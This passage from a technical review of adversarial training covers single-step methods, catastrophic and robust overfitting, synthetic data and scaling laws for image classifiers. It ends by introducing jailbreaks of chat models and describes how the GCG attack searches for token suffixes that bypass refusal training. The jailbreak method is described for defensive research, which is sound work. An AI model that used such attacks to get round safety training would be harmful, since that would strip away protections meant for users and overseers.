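In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tried adding a random step before FGSM and found that it gave little protection against PGD. When Wong and colleagues repeated that method ten times on MNIST, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. Their version, which starts at a random point within the budget and takes a full-sized step, averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a small MNIST network trained this way, they also proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within a budget of 0.1,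 compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

They then added two general speed-ups, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and falls once during training. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step from a random start | 15 | 25 | 6 minutes |
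| "Free", m = 8 | 80 | 13 | 17 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 105 | 17 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps, as in 2017 | 205 | 1,456 | 83 hours |

The times per epoch in the first three rows are almost exactly in the ratio 2 : 1 : 8, as expected from the number of passes. Most of the reduction in training time since 2017 came from the general speed-ups and a smaller network, which cut PGD training from 83 hours to 17 minutes. Replacing PGD with a single step gave a further speed-up of only about three times.

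Wong and colleagues called the single-step method as effective as PGD training, but this is true only when it is compared with the PGD results from 2017. With the speed-ups and 40 epochs, PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the single-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, the single-step method matched "free" training at 43% robust accuracy and took 12 hours instead of 52. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.9% compared with 64.4%.

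### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks with 0.0% robust accuracy had been fairly robust earlier in training, then collapsed within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a case during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The training loss doesn't show the collapse because it is measured only under FGSM, the attack that has stopped working.

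A trainer can detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch, and can keep the last network that still resists the attack. For FGSM training from the original image, the network kept this way had 38.9% robust accuracy but only 71.1% clean accuracy, because training had stopped so early.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, which means that the loss is linear there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by the gradient alignment:

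> the average over (x, y) and random η of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

Here η is uniformly random within the budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles. It dropped sharply when the network collapsed. Even a network with a single convolutional layer can collapse, and one filter is enough to make its loss strongly curved near the training images.

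Researchers proposed two explanations for why a random start helps. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so Wong and colleagues thought the network learned to resist only such perturbations and needed more varied ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training but setting each pixel value's change in the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

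They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping shortens the perturbation, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With the recommended settings, the typical change per pixel value is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. FGSM training without a random start but with a step of 7/255 did about equally well, reaching 45.4% robust accuracy compared with 45.6% with the random start.

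A random start also worked only for budgets up to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which adds to the loss a penalty for poor gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets, but it requires differentiating the gradient itself, which triples the computation needed for FGSM training.

### Stronger noise prevents the collapse

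de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got the same protection from random noise at almost no cost. Their method, N-FGSM, first augments the image with noise and then attacks the noisy copy:

> x′ = x + η, with each ηᵢ uniform between −2ε and 2ε
>
> x″ = x′ + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The network trains on x″. The noise is twice as large as the budget ε, and the method does not clip the result to within ε of the original image.

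Clipping would undo much of the attack. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8, and the noise raises the pixel to 133. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises it to 141. Clipping would then return it to 128, the same value it would give the noisy pixel without the attack, so the gradient step would have no effect. Wong and colleagues had avoided this by keeping the noise within the budget, which also kept the noise weak.

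The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained and tested at each budget, again under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Pairs of passes per batch | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random start | 2 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
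| N-FGSM | 2 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM never collapsed in these runs, whereas even two-step PGD training did at the largest budget. At a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM's clean accuracy was 80.6%, about the same as the 80.7% from ten-step PGD training. Ten-step PGD training was still more robust, by three points at 8/255 and nearly five at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to 44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, and GradAlign's fell to 44.1% and 18.4%.

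This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps only by shortening the perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM typically changes each pixel value by about 12/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. Larger perturbations alone do not help, since FGSM training with larger steps and no noise still ended at zero.

The noise and the attack step have to increase together. With noise up to ε, an attack step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, while a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Training with noise alone gave some robustness at small perturbation budgets but little at larger ones, consistent with earlier tests of noise augmentation. It also lowered clean accuracy much less than training with an attack of similar size.

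de Jorge and colleagues used uniform noise because the budget was in the ℓ∞ norm, but Gaussian noise works as well. With the same standard deviation, about 0.036 for a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.3% compared with 48.1%. In this role, Gaussian-noise augmentation makes a cheap form of adversarial training reliable.

It is less certain why N-FGSM works. After N-FGSM training, the loss surface around test images looked nearly linear, much as it did after GradAlign training, while collapsed networks had sharp peaks close to the image. de Jorge and colleagues link this to Bishop's result that adding noise penalizes steep slopes. Another likely reason is that the attack starts from a different distant point each time, so bending the loss in one small region cannot defeat it.

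The default settings did not suit every case. A wider network needed noise of 4ε at a budget of 16/255, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the researchers had to reduce the attack step at large budgets. On ImageNet, the gain over a random start was only about one point. At 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.1% with N-FGSM, 16.5% with a random start and 0.1% with plain FGSM. N-FGSM also used a different learning-rate schedule on ImageNet. The researchers found this schedule by accident, and it did not help the other two methods.

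Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger pattern. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights. Other remedies listed in *SORA* (2026) include a separate step size for each image and better starting points taken from earlier attacks.

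### Robust overfitting

Even when single-step training does not collapse, robustness can decline slowly. In a longer run of N-FGSM, robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%. PGD training has the same problem. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy on test images throughout. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

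They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network, and its final accuracy varied by about nine points between epochs. Ordinary training, by contrast, can usually continue for as long as developers like without harm. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by half a point while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would miss the decline.

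The two kinds of overfitting require different checks. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images outside the training set.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the network that scored highest. With a ResNet-18, the network they kept had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% reached by the best network at any point in the run.

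Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty to the loss on clean images when an attack changes the predictions, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and test attack. The TRADES result came from a network saved early in training, and when Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from the choice of when to stop training.

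Standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. Final robust accuracy was 44.8% with weight decay and 51.2% with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Larger networks were more robust, but their robust accuracy declined just as much. Only extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Two later remedies act on the weights. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses the averaged network. Adversarial weight perturbation computes each update after shifting the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both on CIFAR-10 with A³, a strong adaptive attack. Weight averaging combined with distillation, in which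 a network learns from another network's outputs, raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 51.8% to 53.5%. A network trained with weight perturbation reached 55.5%, compared with 54.1% for TRADES.

### Memorising hard examples

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues trace robust overfitting to a minority of the training images. They rank images by how often the network misclassifies them during training. After they cut the learning rate, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images hardly changed.

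They then trained networks on only those 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as high as training on the 10,000 easiest. PGD training gave 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 39.6% for the easiest images and 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Removing the hardest 10,000 from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%.

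Their theory uses a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A normal example has one strong feature with mean ηy and many weak features with mean βηy, where βη < ε < η. An attacker with budget ε can therefore reverse the average of a weak feature but not of the strong one. A hard example has no strong feature. It has the weak ones and a "memorisation" feature, whose mean is ηy in training but only βηy on new data. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the weak features no weight and divides the rest:

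> weight on the strong feature ∝ m/(m + n)
>
> weight on the memorisation feature ∝ n/(m + n)

According to the theorems, robust accuracy on new data falls as n grows, for both normal and hard examples. Clean accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones.

This is weak evidence about real networks, because the definition of a hard example assumes that the example contains nothing robust to learn. The formulas also depend on a constant bias in the classifier's score. If the bias is zero, rescaling an example's only feature cannot change the sign of its score, so accuracy does not depend on n. The experiments with real images support the claim better than the theorems do.

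Removing hard images requires a cut-off, and the best one varies with the dataset and budget. Lee and colleagues instead soften the labels. Ordinary label smoothing gives the correct class a target probability slightly below 1 and splits the rest among the other classes. Their method smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so the easiest image keeps its full label. They measure difficulty during the first 90 epochs and start smoothing after that.

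| Dataset, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD training, under A³ | With difficulty-based smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| SVHN | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| STL-10 | 33.1% | 34.8% |

STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. Spreading the same total amount of smoothing evenly over all images gave only 52.0% robust accuracy. On SVHN, accuracy under PGD rose much more, from 52.9% to 76.5%, but accuracy under A³ was only 42.0%, which suggests that smoothing partly masks gradients there.

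On CIFAR-10, adding weight averaging raised robust accuracy further, to 55.9%. Adding smoothing to weight perturbation raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 56.1%, so the two methods probably correct much of the same overfitting.

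## From 2020: synthetic data, larger models and the loss of clean accuracy

The remedies for robust overfitting raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a few points, and adding training images raised it much more. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, and by 2024 the best network had almost 74%. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 images, and most of the gain came from training larger networks on far more images than that, nearly all of them computer-generated.

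### Why robustness takes more examples

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued that a learner may need far more examples to be robust than to be accurate. They used a simple data model in which each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d input values drawn from N(yθ*, σ²I). The vector θ* is the centre of class +1 and has length √d. The noise represents natural variation within a class, not noise that a developer adds.

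Suppose the learner averages y·x over n examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier:

> w = θ* + (σ/√n) z, with z ~ N(0, I)

When d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, training on a single example typically leaves each weight off by about 5, five times its true size. The classifier is still right on over 99.9% of new examples, because the errors in 10,000 weights mostly cancel. An attacker who may change every input value by 0.5 can make these errors add up. The attack lowers the margin by 0.5‖w‖₁, or about 20,000, and the average margin is only about 10,000, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Robust accuracy rises to about 30% with four training examples and to over 99% with ten.

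In general, the attack stops working once n reaches the order of ε²σ². One example is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ is at most on the order of d^¼. At that upper limit, robust learning takes on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can improve on this √d growth by more than a logarithmic factor.

The extra examples don't need labels. A classifier trained on one labelled example is accurate enough to label the others, and the learner can then average over those. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that on the order of √d unlabelled examples are enough in this model. The theory can't be used to calculate how many photographs a real dataset needs, because photographs don't form two round clouds, but it suggests that adding unlabelled ones may help.

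### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

A 2019 paper, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier labelled additional photographs, and a second network then trained adversarially on these and the original images. Later teams replaced the photographs with synthetic images, and diffusion models soon became the standard source. The table gives RobustBench results for CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation limit at or very near 8/255. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers after it are the network's depth and width factor.

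| Year | Added images | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | None | WRN-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.2% |
| 2020 | Photographs | WRN-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | WRN-70-16 | 88.5% | 64.3% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | WRN-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
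| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Five of the rows use the same network design, so network size does not explain the differences between them, though their training recipes also differ. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the source of the 2023 result, used half as many synthetic images as the larger 2021 run but took them from a better generator. It gained 4.6 points of robust accuracy and 4.5 points of clean accuracy over that run.

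Synthetic images help even though the generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier. A likely reason is that memorisation is such a large problem in adversarial training, and a network that sees a new image almost every time has little opportunity to memorise any.

### The TRADES loss

The recent records use TRADES, the 2019 loss that Rice and colleagues had compared with early stopping. TRADES starts from a simple count. An attacker succeeds on an image if the network already gets it wrong, or if the network gets it right but a wrong answer lies within the budget. So

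> robust error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of images in the second group. For the 2024 network in the table, these figures are 26.3%, 6.3% and 20.0%.

PGD training attacks both kinds of error with a single loss. TRADES gives each its own term:

> L(θ, x, y) + β × [ the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

This is the formula of noise-consistency training, with the same class probabilities p(x) and Kullback–Leibler divergence D, but training uses the worst perturbation found by a search instead of an average over random ones. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack. It doesn't use the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. A larger β makes the answers more stable under attack but lowers clean accuracy.

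The search starts from a random perturbation of the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself. With ten attack steps, one training update takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far robustness could be improved with more data and larger networks. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. With few exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once.

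They also varied image quality by using three generators, one of which they ran with five different numbers of denoising steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The seven resulting image sources had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65.

They then fitted a formula to the TRADES loss (β = 5) on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD. With N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, the result is

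> loss ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. Neither affects the third, which depends only on image quality. Poorer images raise the third term and lower the second, so adding more of them helps less. A straight line converts the loss to accuracy:

> robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The formula predicted the losses for two image sources that the team had left out of the fit. It also implies that the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, as in the well-known scaling laws for language models. By this standard, the 2023 record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% under AutoAttack with the same training computation, about a point higher than the record network.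 A developer who wants a model that takes less computation to run can go below the optimal size, since halving it adds only about 10% to the training computation.

The record network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them unique. Training used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula gives about 74% for a network of this size with the best FID. A smaller run with no real images still reached 71.7%.

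### The plateau near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, only the constant 0.48 remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%.

Accuracy approaches either limit slowly as training computation increases. Training the record network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. At 10²⁵ operations, the formula predicts about 80% accuracy with images of roughly the current quality and 86% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024.

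Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated the plateau from networks well below it. Their second formula, which also covers the lowest-quality images, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48 and would put the limit nearer 87%. Both formulas describe wide residual networks trained with one method, so a better method could have a different constant. The slow growth is a safer conclusion than the plateau because all the fits show it.

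### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% could also come from the test itself. The usual perturbation budget is supposed to be too small to change an image's true label. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three team members and GPT-4 the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their record network.

The three people classified about 64% of these images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people classified all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The claim that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels is based on this calculation.

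A stricter count gives a smaller number of invalid images, 727, or 7.3% of the test set. The team accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as a dog where the label was "horse", and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

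The study is small, and its participants worked on the project. They also misclassified more than one in ten of the same images before the attack, so some of the error comes from photographs that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. The close match between 90.5% and the plateau may be partly luck, since the attack would produce different images against a more robust network. Still, the examples are clear enough to show that 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 images. The problem probably affects training too. When the team ran the ordinary ten-step training attack on one test image of a horse, the result looked halfway between a horse and a dog.

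### The highest scores in 2026

The highest robust accuracy that *VanillaBench* listed for CIFAR-10 in July 2026 was 75.28%. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with an extra operation, MeanSparse, inserted after adversarial training. For each feature inside the network, MeanSparse replaces values close to the feature's average with that average. This removes little information from ordinary images and may remove small changes caused by an attack.

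An operation that returns a constant over a range of inputs has zero gradient there, so it can also mask gradients. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, like the one Athalye and colleagues used on thermometer encoding. The table gives such results from RobustBench, including those for CIFAR-100.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
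| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the adaptive attack removed the whole gain. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them, so by April 2026 the unmodified network was first, at 73.71%. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024.

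On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the top entry in *VanillaBench* also uses MeanSparse and reaches 62.12% under AutoAttack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% with a network that is not on that list, a vision transformer with one billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned web images.

Ordinary PGD training at that scale would have taken too much computation, so they did most of the training on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels with a single attack step, then trained briefly at full size with three steps. In trials with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the short final stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled the computation and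 brought no gain.

The web images had captions instead of class labels. A fixed text encoder turned each caption into a vector, and the image network learned to match that vector even when the image was attacked. Scale also improved protection against types of attack not used in training. The network was trained only on ℓ∞-bounded attacks, but it beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 against ℓ1 attacks.

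Larger ordinary models also resist some kinds of image alteration better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models on geometric masks, style changes and other alterations made without access to gradients. The attack success rate fell by 13.4 points with a tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points with a tenfold increase in data. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

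### Is the loss of clean accuracy inevitable?

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by almost eight points, and the network reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD attack. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, regardless of the training method or the amount of data.

Their example has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The average of the weak features almost always predicts y correctly, so an ordinary classifier can rely on them. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy.

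Let p be 0.95. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier that gets these examples right has to side with the weak features. But an attacked example in which the strong feature is right and the weak ones have been reversed looks exactly the same, and such cases are 19 times as common. It follows that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

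> δ × p/(1 − p)

With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, provided the perturbation budget is too small to reverse that feature.

In 2020 Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed that clean accuracy can also fall when no such conflict exists, because there is too little data. They studied linear regression problems in which one predictor is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A small example shows how training on extra, correctly labelled inputs can still increase error. Suppose the correct output for two inputs a and b is 2b, and that in ordinary data a and b are independent with mean zero and mean squares of 10 and 1. The training data so far does not determine either weight, so the learner uses the smallest weights that fit, which are both 0, and has a mean squared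 error of 4.

Now add the input a = b = 1 with its correct output, 2. The smallest weights that fit are 1 and 1, and the mean squared error rises to 11. One more example, a = 1 and b = 0 with output 0, fixes the weights at 0 and 2 and brings the error to zero. The extra constraint does harm because the data doesn't yet determine the weights, and more data removes the harm. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that adding unlabelled data, labelled by an ordinary model, avoids the rise in error in noiseless linear regression. They also found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

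The training procedure may also contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Training with full-strength attacks on images close to a class boundary seems to complicate the boundary without making the network much more robust.

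The leaderboard figures suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. Since 2018, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 87.1% to 93.7%, and robust accuracy from 44.0% to 73.7%. Both could not have risen like this if a conflict as large as the one seen in 2018 were inherent. Combining two networks also recovers some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, has 83.1% and 41.8%, according to RobustBench.

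Some conflict between robustness and clean accuracy seems inherent at the usual budget of 8/255. If an attack within that budget can turn an image of a horse into a convincing image of a dog, a classifier that still labels it "horse" will probably also misclassify some real dogs.

### How large the loss is in practice

Papers on robustness usually report a robust model's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable model trained in the ordinary way. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. About half are compared with a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture, and nearly all the others with one for a related architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

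| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Gap to best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |

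Robust models lose more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget, probably because many of CIFAR-100's classes resemble one another. Only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

The last column overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and often far more training data. The averages also mix models from 2018 to 2024, including some failed defences with almost no robust accuracy. Recent models lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

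Even the comparisons between identical architectures are not controlled experiments. The accuracies of the ordinary networks come from other papers and public model collections, which used different training recipes. Many robust networks were also trained on tens of millions of synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which could make the measured gap in clean accuracy too small.

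### Exponential misalignment

Even the most robust networks may recognise images very differently from people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all possible images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started with random pixel values and followed the gradient to raise the network's confidence in the class until it passed 90%.

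They then measured how many dimensions the samples fill. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

> (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This dimension equals k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary wide residual network. Almost any direction in image space therefore leads to images that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and nearly all of them look like noise to a person. The paper's title refers to the fact that volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

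A set that fills so many dimensions lies close to every image. The squared distance between two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 averages 1/6 per dimension. In a simplified model, a random image can match a d-dimensional set in d directions but differs from it in the remaining D − d, so the squared distance is at least about (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this is 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060.

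Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. A few classes had much lower ratios, such as 80 for deer in a network with 71% robust accuracy, and some samples from those classes were recognisable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio above 1,300 and all the samples looked like noise.

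Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness like that of human vision requires sets with about as few dimensions as real photographs. They don't derive a maximum robust accuracy from this. If they are right, the best networks are still far from that robustness, because their sets have 250 dimensions compared with 10 for real photographs, and more adversarial training will help only to the extent that it continues to shrink these sets.

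The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because the measurement partly repeats the robustness test. When a tiny change makes a network confident about random noise, the samples stay close to the noise they started from, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. The 90% threshold also excludes most real photographs of the class from a robust network's sampled set, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real test images, while ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident.

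## From 2023: language models trained against perturbed embeddings and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often bypass this training with a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out an answer the model would normally refuse. In 2023 an attack called GCG automated the search for such prompts, and researchers began looking for a form of adversarial training that would stop it.

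Adversarial training for images does not carry over directly to language models. PGD changes pixel values in many small steps, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The goal also differs, since an image classifier should keep its label when the image changes slightly, while a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt looks like.

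A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that can be adjusted by small amounts. In 2016, Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow trained small text classifiers on embeddings they had moved a short distance in the direction that raised the loss. They did this to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to protect against attackers. Researchers began using the idea to defend chat models only in 2024.

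### Training on token-level attacks

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of tokens to a harmful request to make a particular harmful answer more likely. At each step it uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, tries several hundred of them and keeps the best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, reports that one such attack on a seven-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor.

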